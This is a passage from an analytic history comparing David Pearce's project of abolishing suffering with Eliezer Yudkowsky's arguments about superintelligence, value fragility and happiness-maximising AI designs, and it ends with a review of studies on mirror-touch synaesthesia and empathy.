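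Bostrom, who later became famous for warning about superintelligence, also suggested that it might abolish suffering quickly. He thought people should take account of the abolitionist perspective, but said that abolition would not happen overnight without either "the intervention of a superintelligence" or the destruction of all life on Earth. This is claim (1) in its strongest form, since it concerns what a superintelligence could do. He didn't say what it would want, and five years later he published the orthogonality thesis, which implies that its intelligence alone would not determine its goals.

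In the interview, Lomeña asked about popular fears of technology, including what he called the "Terminator argument", but neither Bostrom nor Pearce explained why an AI might be dangerous. Bostrom gave pandemic disease, natural or engineered, as his example of a sensible fear. Pearce named bioterrorism and "grey goo", tiny machines that copy themselves out of control. He expected that self-sustaining bases on the Moon and Mars would soon make extinction much less likely. Such bases would be a good defence against a plague but a poor one against a superintelligence that tried to use all the matter it could reach.

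Pearce had a strong reason to worry about extinction. He said that humans are the only species capable of ending suffering in all sentient life, so it was critical that they survive long enough to become something better. The Singularity Institute agreed that human survival was critical, although it had a different danger in mind.

### "Superintelligence, superlongevity and superhappiness"

Pearce often sums up transhumanism in three words. His earliest datable use of them together seems to be in the same interview, where he asked why people should not replace the "genetic roulette of natural selection" with "genetically preprogrammed superhappiness, superlongevity and superintelligence". This wording comes from the copy on his own website. A magazine reprint of the interview, *Transhumanism; Nick Bostrom and David Pearce Talk to Andrés Lomeña*, cuts off the English text just before the three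 words.

Pearce used the three words here to describe traits that parents might one day choose for their children. Superintelligence was one such trait, like long life or a cheerful temperament. He didn't suggest that any one of the three would produce the others. By September 2014, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *What is Transhumanism?* (2014) was presenting them as the "three dominant areas" of transhumanism. In 2017 Pearce was calling for a "Triple S" civilisation.

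The formula is a list of aims, and Pearce did not expect greater intelligence to bring happiness by itself. In January 2011 he repeated to Vallinder that superintelligence would not make people much happier unless somebody also reset their hedonic set-points. He thought a superintelligence could be as miserable as anyone else.

Pearce came closer to asserting a causal link in a manifesto dated July 2026, *Superintelligence, Superlongevity, and Superhappiness*. He wrote that "the transformer revolution in artificial intelligence", named after the type of neural network behind today's language models, may have brought all three aims much nearer. He imagined "expert abolitionist AI" advising prospective parents, and AI monitoring every cubic metre of the living world. But these systems are tools, and Pearce believes that digital computers have no experiences. The superintelligences in his title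 are humanity's descendants, with edited genes and computer chips in their brains. In his account, AI speeds up the biological work, and people still decide its purpose.

Pearce spent much of the manifesto on conflicts between his three aims. One concerns what a blissful superintelligence would know about suffering. He thought that if life ranged from +70 to +100 on the hedonic scale, nobody would much want to revisit the +60s, let alone anything below zero. He also thought a deep understanding of suffering "would drive anyone insane". He tentatively predicted that superintelligences would choose "invincible super-ignorance" of it.

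This prediction is awkward for Pearce, who had hoped that understanding would lead to compassion. He answered that he urgently wants to prevent cluster headaches even though he has no wish to know what one feels like. That is reasonable for a person who has felt other kinds of pain, but less convincing for beings who have forgotten what pain is. Pearce once hoped that humanity's descendants would rescue any suffering animals on other planets. Descendants who had forgotten pain might never think to look for it there, so they would at least have to finish abolishing suffering before they forgot about it.

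The other conflicts are about identity. A person who became vastly more intelligent, or who lived so long in bliss that every unhappy memory disappeared, might no longer be the same person. Pearce had long told doubters that they could raise their set-points and keep their values and relationships. For example, he promised rival football supporters that they could stay loyal to their teams. In 2026 he called this reassurance "my transhumanist pitch to a conservative audience" and said that it was "just verbiage". He didn't think the loss mattered, but many of the people he was trying to persuade would disagree, and they would have less reason to accept a higher set-point if it eventually made them lose the things they cared about.

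### From a thousand years to this century

Pearce's predicted dates appear to have moved from the distant future to within the lifetimes of people now alive, but he was not always predicting the same thing.

| Year | What Pearce was dating | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | The disappearance of the biological basis of suffering | Over the next thousand years or so |
| 2007 | Suffering becoming optional | Over the next few centuries |
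| 2010 | Computers able to help redesign ecosystems | This century |
| 2011 | The last unpleasant experience | Several centuries hence |
| 2025 | The time that suffering still has left | At least several centuries |
| 2026 | A "triple-S" civilisation coming within reach | Later this century and beyond |

The predictions from 1995, 2011 and 2025 are about when suffering will end. The predicted time shortened from about a thousand years to several centuries by 2011, then stayed roughly the same. In 2011 Pearce kept his example of a tiny pain in some humble marine invertebrate and changed only the date. The predictions from 2007, 2010 and 2026 are about what people will be able to do. Those predicted dates have come closer, and the latest prediction depends on AI.

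The 2026 manifesto presents an end to suffering by 2100 as a possibility rather than a forecast. Pearce wrote that AI "could" bring his civilisation within reach, and the words "and beyond" leave the end date open. He described himself as "still pessimistic about timescales", mainly because evolution has inclined men to wage war and they now have weapons of mass destruction. A preface to the 2007 talks, published under Pearce's name (Pearce 2026), is similarly cautious and refers to the original's "perhaps excessive confidence in the pace of civilizational change".

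The gap between the two sets of dates fits his view of who would end suffering. AI might find the right genes within decades, but parents would still have to decide whether to use them.

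## Yudkowsky's change of mind and his reply to hedonism, 1996 to 2009

In the 1990s, Pearce expected people to decide whether to end suffering, while Yudkowsky wanted to hand every important decision to a superintelligence. In *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law*, Yudkowsky (1996), then 17, announced two essays to the Extropians, a mailing list where many transhumanists argued. One, "Staring into the Singularity", offered an "Interim Meaning of Life", which was to get to the Singularity as fast as possible.

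Yudkowsky argued in the essay that problems are hard only for minds of a certain level. He thought a slightly better mind would find some seemingly impossible problems obvious, and a much better one would find them all obvious. He thought this was also true of questions about how to live. In December 1996, in *Re: Extropian Form Letter*, he discussed whether people should give up their bodies and move their minds into computers. He wrote that by the time anyone had to choose, "we'll be so smart that the correct choice will be totally obvious".

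He also hoped to end human misery. In the version of the essay that was online by 2000, he listed torture chambers, disease, old age and world hunger, and wrote that people could end all of them by creating greater intelligence. He may have written this passage after 1996, since a commenter on *Timeline of major Eliezer Yudkowsky publications* could find no copy older than a 2000 update.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry partly because he thought humanity would otherwise destroy itself. *Re: Yudkowsky's AI (again)* (den Otter, March 1999) quotes him as giving humanity at most a 30% chance of survival. He considered 2020 the most realistic date for a self-improving AI, but he expected a nanotechnology war before 2015.

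### A morality that nobody knew

Yudkowsky did not claim to know what a superintelligence would do. In *Frequently Asked Questions About the Meaning of Life*, Yudkowsky (1999) wrote that humanity's role was "to become or create our successors", who would have to find out what "the ultimate ends of existence" were. He wrote that people alive at the time might live to see those ends.

In January 1999, Yudkowsky set out the philosophy behind this, which he called Externalism, in *Re: Subjective Morality* (Yudkowsky, 1999). He gave it three rules: morality is a fact about the world, like the mass of a particle; nobody yet knows what it requires; and, since human instincts have no influence on it, it is probably as strange as quantum physics.

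The third rule separates him from Pearce, who thought he already knew what was valuable, namely pleasant experience. If morality is as strange as quantum physics, it might not require anyone to end suffering. So the young Yudkowsky held something close to claim (3), which says that any sufficiently intelligent mind would end suffering. He thought such a mind would do what is right, and he hoped that doing right and ending suffering would coincide.

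The day after setting out his three rules, Yudkowsky suggested in another post that objective morality could be defined as "the set of choices made by an SI" (a superintelligence). Under this definition, whatever a superintelligence does is right, even if it makes paperclips, so the fact that it does what is right gives nobody a reason to be pleased. The definition is attractive only if superintelligences all agree or at least rule out some choices as objectively wrong, as he expected they would. In March 1999 he wrote, in a reply to Lee Daniel Crocker, that with enough superintelligence the two of them would reach the same truth "no matter what ideas we started out with". But he also mentioned the possibility that the most advanced minds would be sensitive to their starting conditions.

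Bostrom had already challenged him on this in December 1998, in an exchange that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted in his answer. Bostrom pointed out that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked. He thought a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but might not act on that knowledge. He wanted people to build strong moral drives into superintelligences, including a high value on human survival.

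Yudkowsky called this "exactly the wrong answer". He argued that people would make mistakes in writing down the values, and that a self-improving mind might amplify those mistakes rather than correct them. A machine with a rigid definition of "human" might keep people alive forever while forbidding them to do anything about their boredom. He wanted an AI that sought correct answers, not one with a particular set built in. When Bostrom said that people would in any case want to make sure the machines were kind to humans, Yudkowsky replied that doing so would be immoral.

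Bostrom (1998) answered the next day that a superintelligence could work out how people meant their moral terms to apply, so people would not need to foresee every case. This reasonably answers the problem of rigid definitions, provided the machine aims to follow what people meant. Yudkowsky had no argument that a machine seeking correct answers would find any about morality, but he wrote that he hoped and prayed it would.

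### How he gave it up

In a series of autobiographical blog posts in 2008, Yudkowsky described his old reasoning and how he had abandoned it. He had argued that if some things really are valuable, a superintelligence will probably discover what they are and pursue them. If nothing is valuable, a world in which the machine kills everyone is no worse than this one. Building the machine therefore offers a possible gain if anything is valuable and risks nothing otherwise.

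The mistake is in the second case. He had assumed that something could be valuable only if some argument for it would persuade every possible mind. If no such argument exists, there is still a great deal to lose. A child's life matters to her parents, and to nearly everyone else, even if a machine could understand all their reasons and remain unmoved.

He came to see this gradually. Around 2000 he began to work on how to give an AI a morality, as a fallback in case life turned out to have no objective meaning. By his own account, he had still not admitted to any important mistake. But the fallback let him doubt the old theory without concluding that the future was hopeless, and over the next few years he believed it less and less.

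The technical work also changed how he pictured an AI. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), Yudkowsky treated a machine's benevolence as something its designers had to produce. Yudkowsky (2004) considered even the word "intelligence" misleading and wrote that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate. An optimization process steers the world towards whatever outcomes its goals rank highest, and it would investigate morality only if that served its goals. He came to believe that his original plan could have killed everyone if it had succeeded.

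Yudkowsky's account of his private reasoning is from memory, but his posts from the 1990s confirm where he started. In 1998 he feared that a small error in an AI's values could lead to a disaster, and used this as a reason not to give it any. Ten years later he still feared this, but concluded that people had to get the values right. In 2004 he proposed that the AI work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer. The AI would still be discovering something nobody knew, but it would look for it in human minds.

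### The pill for scientific discovery

In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky argued against happiness as the goal designers should choose, though it is an obvious candidate. The essay begins with his conversation with the futurist Greg Stock, who had predicted that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery. Yudkowsky said he would not take them. Stock replied that the pills would be so much more fun that real science could not compete, and Yudkowsky said that in that case he would make sure never to take them.

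He agreed that happiness matters. He takes ibuprofen for a headache while writing a blog post, and is glad when the pain stops, but he also has other reasons for what he does that day. Showing that happiness is the only thing of value would require showing that it is the *only* consequence anyone has reason to care about, which is much harder than showing that it is usually one of them. He added that if people cared only about their own good feelings, it would be hard to explain how they could care about anyone else's happiness for its own sake.

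Yudkowsky also did not think that discoveries or works of art have value without anyone to experience them. He saw no value in a screensaver producing beautiful pictures in a locked room. His intuition was that full value requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys making it. For the same reason, he would refuse to live in a simulated world among people with no minds, even if he could take a pill to forget that it was simulated. He cared whether people had reached a good future by their own efforts or because something powerful had manipulated them.

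The example resembles the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine", and hedonists can give the same reply to both. People may refuse the pill because they are attached to the life they know, or because they can't quite imagine the pill working. Yudkowsky's refusal is good evidence about what he wants, but it doesn't prove that a life with the pill would be worse. What people want is still important when designing an AI, because if many people would refuse the pill, a machine that gave it to everyone would override them.

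Yudkowsky had been thinking for some years about what a good future would contain. In *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), he tried to show that a mind with unlimited time could have unlimited fun of a kind philosophers need not object to, which ruled out repeating one pleasure for ever.

In *Value is Fragile* (January 2009), Yudkowsky argued that losing even one part of human values could ruin the future. His example was boredom. A machine with every human value except the wish for new experiences would find the best possible experience and repeat it without end. He compared this to dialling a phone number with nine of the ten digits right, which does not connect the caller to somebody 90% similar to the person they wanted. The comparison is persuasive for values like boredom that shape how all the others are pursued, but it is less clear that every value is like this. A future without any appreciation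 of opera, for example, might be only a little worse.

On this view, a machine whose only goal is to maximise happiness lacks nearly all human values. It would do away with science, friendship and freedom wherever it could produce more happiness without them.

### Machines trained on smiles

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, had suggested a more careful plan than a happiness pill. Engineers would first train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic motive, so that the machines were rewarded when people were happy.

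Yudkowsky criticised the proposal in a paper on AI and existential risk that he circulated in draft in 2006. He asked whether such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. If its training examples are photographs of smiling and frowning people, "a happy person" and "a smile-shaped pattern" both fit the examples, because no photograph shows a smile without a person. The difference becomes important only when the machine is powerful enough to make smile-shaped patterns by the trillion, which takes far less matter than making people happy.

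Hibbard replied that no person would mistake a molecular smiley face for a happy human, and that a superintelligence would recognise human emotions better than people do. But a machine can distinguish the two and still have the smiley face as its goal. Hibbard's answer works only if engineers can make the machine's goal depend on its better understanding rather than its early training.

The argument continued in June 2006 on SL4, a mailing list about the Singularity. In *Re: Two draft papers*, a reply to a member called Robin Lee Powell, Hibbard (2006) listed conditions that a critic's scenario would have to respect. The machine should average people's happiness, so that it has no reason just to increase the number of people. It should count the dead as maximally unhappy, so that it does not kill unhappy people. It should also give more weight to unhappiness than to happiness, which would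 have appealed to Pearce.

If three people's happiness is 8, 6 and −4 on a scale from −10 to +10, their average is about 3.3. If the third person died and dropped out of the calculation, the average would rise to 7, so the machine would have a reason to kill. Counting the dead as −10 removes that reason, because the average would fall to about 1.3 instead. But if the machine permanently switches on everyone's pleasure centres, all three people score 10 and the average is as high as it can be.

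This was Powell's objection. Hibbard answered that most people would not recognise such humans as satisfied with their lives, and neither would a machine with human-level understanding. By long-term satisfaction he meant lives that contain love, meaningful work, physical activity and good conversation. He had already made this distinction in *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (2005).

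The reply is stronger than Powell allowed, but it broadens "happiness" to include most of what Yudkowsky had listed as separate values. The machine would then need to learn a long and complicated goal, and happiness would lose the simplicity that made it attractive. Hibbard also wanted the machine to keep relearning what satisfaction looks like as people change. A machine that could change people might make them easier to satisfy, then relearn what satisfaction looks like from the people it had changed.

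Hibbard finally asked why a machine that understood people so well would do something they clearly did not want. Powell answered that he cared about what people say they want, while Hibbard's machine would pursue only what makes them happy. Hibbard thought that what people say is part of how they express their emotions, but he allowed that a superintelligence might need other motives too. The matter came to seem settled in the Singularity Institute's circle. A draft *Singularity FAQ* stated that simple utilitarian designs for Friendly AI "will fail", and a reader asked for a reference.

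### What Yudkowsky thought about removing pain

Yudkowsky discussed Pearce in *Serious Stories*, published on 8 January 2009. He quoted the manifesto's opening prediction that technology will abolish suffering in all sentient life, and called Pearce "very probably right about the feasibility part". He therefore accepted claim (1), but doubted whether people should want an end to suffering.

In the post, Yudkowsky considered, without endorsing, an argument from fiction that every good life needs a little pain. Stories need things to go wrong, and those in which everything goes right are painful to read, so a world without pain would have no stories worth reading. The argument's other premise is that nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about. Yudkowsky pointed out that good stories and good lives are different things, since most people go years without being shot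 at by assassins and don't feel that their lives are emptier for it.

He then asked whether removing pain would create a new lowest point, so that a speck of dust in the eye became the new torture. His answer supports Pearce. It would not do so for an idealised agent, for the reason given in the dental abscess example. But Yudkowsky noted that human brains have separate circuits for pleasure and pain. Some people are born unable to feel pain, and he had never heard that they find a lack of pleasure intolerable. They do have to check themselves for cuts and burns, but he guessed that an urge to avoid damage could replace pain without hurting.

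Yudkowsky also thought there was something unbalanced about the human mind, because a novice can cause agony in seconds but nobody can produce an equally intense pleasure so easily. This might suggest that suffering matters more than happiness, or only that happiness is harder to produce. One commenter on the original post gave each explanation a 50% chance. The commenter supposed that avoiding great suffering was 100 times as important as producing great happiness if the first explanation was right, and equally important if the second was.

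The commenter then found that the average depends on the unit. If happiness is always worth 1, suffering is worth 1 or 100, which averages 50.5, so preventing it is about 50 times as important. If suffering is always worth 1, happiness is worth 1 or 0.01, which averages 0.505, so preventing suffering is only about twice as important. Someone unsure about negative utilitarianism therefore can't settle how much to favour it by averaging alone.

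As an alternative to Pearce's world, Yudkowsky suggested removing only the pain that destroys people. He called this "the path of courage".

| Pain he would remove | Pain he would keep |
|---|---|
| Torture | The pain that keeps a finger out of a fire |
| Starvation and AIDS | Guilt at having hurt a friend |
| Child abuse that produces more abusers | The end of a love affair |
| Drudgery that drives people towards suicide | A broken leg, in people strong enough to bear it |

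His reason was caution about deleting large parts of human nature, since he did not know how many could go before a person collapsed into something simpler that only pursued pleasure. But he admitted that he might just be afraid of a very different world. Children who grew up without cancer or slavery would not feel that their world had already changed enough, and might go on to remove heartbreak as well. He asked whether there was then any point in delaying the last step, and answered, "I don't know."

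Abolitionists want to end *involuntary* suffering, so they don't object to an adult who chooses to keep the capacity for heartbreak. This makes the disagreement narrower than it looks. Children are the difficult case because someone has to decide what they will be able to feel before they can choose, and a child born on the path of courage will one day suffer without having agreed to it.

### The manifesto on the mailing lists

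The manifesto had reached Yudkowsky's circle long before 2009. On 13 December 1996, Crosby told the Extropians in *Hedonistic Imperative* (Crosby, 1996) that members had mentioned the manifesto several times, but nobody had discussed it in depth since the list moved to a more open platform that August. Crosby did not object to drugs that raise intelligence or to some redesign of the emotions. But he thought that humans and their descendants could never fully escape evolution, and that any plan to eliminate all unpleasant experience would face serious problems.

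Crosby suggested that people might not be discussing the manifesto because, "as Eliezer might say", only the "Powers", meaning superintelligences, could decide such a question. This was Crosby's guess, but it fits what Yudkowsky was writing that month. No direct exchange between Yudkowsky and Pearce about the manifesto has been found on the list, and it is unclear whether they had one on SL4. The surviving record is incomplete, and Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Nextropians*, was horrified to learn that nobody had archived the early years of the Extropians list. Yudkowsky and Pearce did argue in public in 2013.

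### Whether gradients of bliss answer him

Pearce's usual reply to people who value more than happiness is that they can keep their other values. In a comment reproduced on HedWeb, he told a Reddit user that "existing values and preference architecture" can survive a higher set-point, and that he wanted to offer well-being as an option for anyone who wants it. (By 2026 he no longer stood by this for the very long run.)

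The reply largely answers the objection about the pill. A scientist with a higher set-point would still want to make real discoveries and would feel better after making one than after failing. Stock's pill replaces the discovery, while Pearce's programme only changes how the scientist feels while looking for it. The reply also partly answers the objection about manipulation, since people would choose the change themselves, though their children could not choose it.

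It is less successful against the caution in *Serious Stories*. Someone whose lover leaves might drop from 90 to 70 on Pearce's scale and still be happier than anyone alive today. Pearce would say the drop preserves what matters about love. Yudkowsky might wonder whether someone blissful on the day of the separation still loves as people do now. Neither can point to an example, because nobody has lived that way.

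The reply doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection to happiness as the goal of an AI. A machine that valued only happiness would have no reason to let people keep their other values if it could make them happier by removing those values, or to keep gradients if constant bliss scored higher. Pearce was not proposing such a machine, but he wrote in the manifesto that value is a kind of experience that can be maximised. Anyone who gave a powerful AI that theory as its goal would get the result Yudkowsky feared.

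## Pearce's 2012 argument that superintelligence would end suffering

In 2007 Pearce set aside the idea that superintelligence entails "superempathy" because it was controversial, but he argued for it in *The Biointelligence Explosion*, his chapter in a 2012 book of essays on the Singularity. In a section headed "Does Full-Spectrum Superintelligence Entail Benevolence?", he answered that it does. He uses "full-spectrum superintelligence" to mean a superintelligence that grasps what experiences feel like as well as formal and physical facts.

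Pearce spread the argument over several parts of the chapter and did not number its steps. Put in order, they are:

1. Sentient agents mostly seek happiness and avoid suffering.
2. Intelligence makes agents better at getting what they seek, so very intelligent sentient agents will end their own suffering.
3. This doesn't yet help anyone else, because wanting to be happy is different from wanting everyone to be happy.
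4. A true superintelligence has to grasp every first-person perspective, meaning how things feel to each being that feels anything.
5. Anyone who adequately grasps agony is moved to stop it.
6. So a true superintelligence would act to end all the suffering within its reach.

Pearce conceded that benevolence and intelligence seem at first to be "orthogonal concepts", and that a malevolent God is not obviously incoherent. Some sociopaths do well on IQ tests, know that their victims suffer and don't care. He also granted that people might program a powerful computer that has no feelings to fill the universe with bliss or with misery, and that it would not know the difference. His conclusion that superintelligence would end suffering therefore covers only minds that have feelings and understand the feelings of others. Pearce kept revising the web version of the chapter until 2016, but he left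 these steps almost unchanged.

### Happiness as a goal

Pearce based the first step partly on biology. He wrote that all sentient animals have a "pleasure-pain axis" and prefer one end of it to the other, and that the opioid and dopamine systems behind it extend "from flatworms to humans". He also quoted Pascal's view that all men seek happiness, even "those who hang themselves".

In 1995 Pearce had used introspection to support a weak form of psychological hedonism. In 2012 he supported the strong form by citing a 1987 paper by the psychologist Robert Cialdini about whether people who help others out of empathy do so selflessly or selfishly. Either answer would concern only one kind of behaviour, so it couldn't show that every choice has the same motive.

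Pearce admitted that the universal theory is "plagued with anomalies, circularities and complications". He didn't list them, because a discussion "would take us too far afield". The manifesto's example of the dying soldier is circular, because a hedonist can make the theory fit whatever the soldier does. An anomaly would be a patient who insists on hearing the truth about a tumour while expecting it to spoil their remaining months.

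So Pearce fell back on what he called a truism, that happiness is "typically one of our goals". This is a much weaker claim, but it may be enough for the second step if people can become happier with little loss to their other goals. For example, happiness might count for a tenth of what matters to someone, and everything else for nine-tenths. A treatment that raises their happiness by 20 points is then worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 points to them. If it has no other effects, they have reason to take it. If it also sets their other goals back by 3 points, the loss is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 points, and they should refuse. Gradients of bliss are supposed to keep that loss close to zero.

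The truism doesn't support Pearce's bolder suggestion that happiness is the "attractor" towards which rational sentient life is heading. Greater intelligence would help this person get more of everything, but it would not by itself make happiness count for more than a tenth. Pearce thought happiness already counts for more than people realise. He argued that natural selection disguises the pursuit of happiness as the pursuit of other things, and that "even our loftiest intellectual pursuits" depend on the same reward pathways. But those pathways are presumably active both in a mathematician who wants a proof and in one who wants the thrill of finding it, so their activity can't show which of the two a person wants.

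### Minds absorbed in pleasure

In the second step, Pearce used "intelligence" roughly as Bostrom did, defining it as the capacity to achieve one's goals "in a wide range of environments". If happiness is one of an agent's goals, more intelligence should make it happier. Human history doesn't support this, as Pearce had long maintained. He blamed genetic set-points, but the second step still lacks a historical example.

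One of the chapter's own examples counts against its argument. In 1999 Joe Tsien and colleagues gave mice extra copies of a gene for a receptor involved in learning. The mice learned better but were also more sensitive to pain. Pearce imagined a person who makes the same change and then adds a variant of the pain gene SCN9A to offset the added sensitivity. Someone has to choose both changes, because improving learning doesn't also alter the pain gene.

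A bigger difficulty is that intelligent agents might end their own suffering by wireheading, which would leave them no further reason to think about anyone else. Pearce wrote that they should look for "maximally cost-effective ways to deliver happiness", and wireheading may be the most efficient way. A wireheaded mind might not need to be very intelligent either. Illah Nourbakhsh, a roboticist whose sceptical commentary follows the chapter, joked that people could program themselves for maximal happiness even if their upgraded selves were "mediocre and buggy".

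Pearce answered that natural selection works against wireheading. Wireheads have no interest in raising children, so others outbreed them. He expected "severe selection pressure" of the same kind against superintelligences that turn inward while others spread across the galaxy. Suppose 990 of 1,000 superintelligences wirehead themselves and never reproduce, while the other ten double in number every generation. After ten generations there are 10,240 of the reproducing kind, about 91% of the total. The 990 wireheads are still happy, but they have little influence on what happens in the galaxy.

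Selection of this kind doesn't favour compassion either. Suppose two kinds of mind start out equally numerous. One doubles every generation, while the other multiplies by only 1.8 because it spends some of its resources on relieving suffering. After 50 generations, the compassionate kind makes up about 0.5 per cent of the total. Pearce expected successful superintelligences to be "social rather than solipsistic", but social minds can be ruthless to outsiders, as he often said of humans. Compassionate minds would do well only if helping others took very few resources, or if they could stop the rest from competing.

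Pearce noticed that if selection removes minds in uniform bliss, it might seem to rule out great happiness for everyone. He proposed gradients of bliss as the answer, but accepted that "gradients of misery" also allow an agent to perform well. Selection therefore doesn't favour bliss, and minds have to choose it. He also wrote that natural selection had worked against lifelong bliss in the past, because discontent, jealousy and anxiety helped genes to spread. If discontented minds also turn out to be better at colonising the galaxy, selection could work against bliss again.

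### Grasping every point of view

So far the argument is about each agent's own happiness. Pearce warned that extending it to everyone's happiness would commit the fallacy of composition. "We're not all closet utilitarians," he wrote, and Genghis Khan "wasn't trying to spread universal bliss". He had accepted this point in the manifesto too, where he relied on cheap technology and people's self-interest to get from each agent's happiness to everyone's. In 2012 he relied on a claim about knowledge instead.

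Pearce assumed that experiences are physical states. If they are, how a burn feels to somebody is a fact about the world, just as the mass of an electron is. Pearce thought that a mind that knew all of physics but could not find out anything about such facts would be missing something fundamental and could not count as superintelligent, because "superintelligence can't be constitutionally stupid".

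He illustrated this with a tribe of people who were all born blind and reason extremely well. One of them takes a drug that produces visual experiences and insists that they are profoundly significant. The others think he sounds psychotic. Sighted people know he is right, but the rest of the tribe could not discover this by reasoning, however carefully they did it. On Pearce's view, a machine without feelings would be in the same position about pain.

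Pearce listed six abilities that full-spectrum superintelligence requires. One is "mind-reading", the everyday skill of working out what others think, want and feel. Another is a way to tell the important from the trivial, which he thought the pleasure-pain axis provides. IQ tests measure neither of these; they measure the kind of intelligence used in mathematics and science, which he called "autistic" and put last on his list. He thought it absurd to leave mind-reading out of a definition of intelligence, because he credited it with making humans the most successful species on the planet.

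This is reasonable as a complaint about IQ tests. In the slides for a talk, *What Is Empathetic Superintelligence?*, Pearce considered the objection that "empathetic intelligence" is really just agreeableness, a personality trait. He replied that mind-reading is hard mental work, since it can involve keeping track of what one person thinks that another hopes that a third believes. But he added that a partial grasp of other minds also makes people better interrogators and torturers. In the chapter he made a similar point about the hormone oxytocin, which strengthens bonds within a group and can increase hostility to outsiders. So cruel people can also have the skill that he had shown to be part of intelligence.

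Pearce's remedy was impartiality. He thought evolution had given everyone an "egocentric delusion" that the world centred on them, and that a mind without it would give everybody's feelings their proper weight. He applied the same reasoning to the sociopath who knows that his victims are in pain, arguing that such a person has a poor grasp of the pain itself. Pearce suggested that perhaps all humans are "ignorant quasi-sociopaths" by the standards of a superintelligence.

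Giving equal weight to everyone's pain looks like a moral choice, though Pearce counted it as part of seeing the world accurately. Someone who believed their own toothache was special from the point of view of the universe would be mistaken. But a woman with toothache can accept that a stranger's is just as real and still ring the dentist about her own, and she doesn't seem to be wrong about any fact.

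Being able to grasp something is also different from grasping it all the time. Pearce first wrote that full-spectrum superintelligence entails "the cognitive capacity" to grasp all possible first-person perspectives, but a few sentences later he wrote that it "grasps all possible first-person perspectives" and "acts accordingly". A surgeon may be able to imagine how a patient will feel after an operation but choose not to while operating, and nobody would think the surgeon less intelligent for it. A superintelligence could likewise have the ability and seldom use it, especially if using it hurt. In 2026 Pearce predicted that superintelligences would choose to remain ignorant of suffering, which means they would not be full-spectrum superintelligences by his 2012 standard.

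Pearce also made a more practical argument, that a machine that didn't understand feelings would have to predict people from the physics of their brains, which would take longer than the age of the universe. But he allowed that simple regularities predict a lot of behaviour, such as Fred's daily walk to the bus stop. He said his case for biological minds "isn't decisive", and thought it safest to be agnostic about whether machines would ever match human mind-reading. If a machine without feelings did match it, an agent could predict people very well without sharing any of their experiences.

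### People who feel the touch they see

Pearce used people with mirror-touch synaesthesia as an example of minds in which understanding pain goes together with caring about it. People with this condition feel a touch on their own body when they see someone touch another person. One survey found it in 1.6% of students. Pearce, who called such people "hyper-empathetic" in his slides, wrote that a mirror-touch synaesthete who sees you cut yourself is liable to feel a stab of pain "as acutely as you do". He thought this made deliberate unfriendliness "in effect, biologically impossible".

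His source in the slides was a 2007 study by Michael Banissy and Jamie Ward. Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016) reviewed its results in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy* before testing them on more people. Banissy and Ward had given ten mirror-touch synaesthetes the Empathy Quotient questionnaire. Their total scores did not differ from those of a control group, but they scored higher on one of the questionnaire's three parts, emotional reactivity, averaging 17.2 against 13.56. Goller and colleagues later found raised emotional reactivity in amputees who had acquired mirror-touch sensations, but that is an unusual form of the condition.

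Baron-Cohen and colleagues recruited 46 people with mirror-touch synaesthesia, 36 who associate letters or numbers with colours, and 46 with no synaesthesia. Not everyone completed every test. These are the average scores of the first and last groups:

| Measure | Mirror-touch | No synaesthesia |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy Quotient, total | 43.3 | 47.7 |
| Cognitive empathy | 15.1 | 16.0 |
| Emotional reactivity | 12.6 | 14.0 |
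| Social skills | 6.5 | 8.2 |
| Judging feelings from photographs of eyes | 26.2 | 27.2 |
| Autistic traits | 22.7 | 17.2 |

Only the differences in social skills and autistic traits were statistically significant, and neither supports Pearce's argument. The mirror-touch group was also no better at recognising emotions in photographs of whole faces. Of the 135 people with mirror-touch in the wider sample, 30% reported an autism diagnosis. Baron-Cohen and colleagues had recruited partly through an autism database, which may explain the high figure. Even so, the overlap fits poorly with Pearce's view. He treated "autistic" intelligence and mirror-touch as opposite extremes, and cited Baron-Cohen for the contrast between the two styles of thinking.

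The study could have missed a real difference, because people diagnosed themselves online and only 44 of the 135 went on to take a test with short films. But the 2007 result is weaker still, since it came from ten people and one part of one questionnaire. Some newer evidence supports Pearce. *Vicarious experiences of touch (mirror touch) in a Chinese sample* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2022) reports that a 2018 study by Ward, Schnakenberg and Banissy again linked mirror-touch to emotional reactivity, and also to the recognition of facial expressions. Mirror-touch synaesthetes may well react more strongly to other people's feelings, but the evidence that they are more empathetic in general is poor.

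Another problem is that films of objects being touched also produced sensations. Some films showed a hand touching a person's face or neck, and others showed a hand touching a fan, a lamp or a loudspeaker. On a scale from 0 to 5, Baron-Cohen and colleagues found that the sensations averaged 1.48 for people and 1.10 for objects, a significant difference, though both were mild. Someone who feels a touch on the neck when a hand touches a lamp can't be sharing the lamp's point of view, because a lamp has no feelings.

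Li and colleagues came closer to testing whether mirror-touch makes people friendly. They showed 298 Chinese students 14 films of someone touching a woman's face or hands, sometimes with the tip of a knife, and counted how many films made each student feel a touch. If Pearce is right, students with higher counts should be less aggressive. Among the 199 who completed a general aggression questionnaire, the correlation was practically zero (0.018). Two measures of more specific kinds of aggression gave 0.015 and 0.043. The sample of 199 is too small to rule out a weak correlation in the direction Pearce would expect, down to about −0.12. Most of the students also felt little or nothing, so people with very strong sensations could still be different.

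The only correlation that survived correction for multiple comparisons was with anxiety, and it was weak, at 0.179. The link makes sense if other people's pain feels as if it is happening to you. In his slides, Pearce quoted a synaesthete called Alice, who looks away from bloodthirsty films and couldn't understand how anyone enjoys them "when I can not only not look but also feel it".

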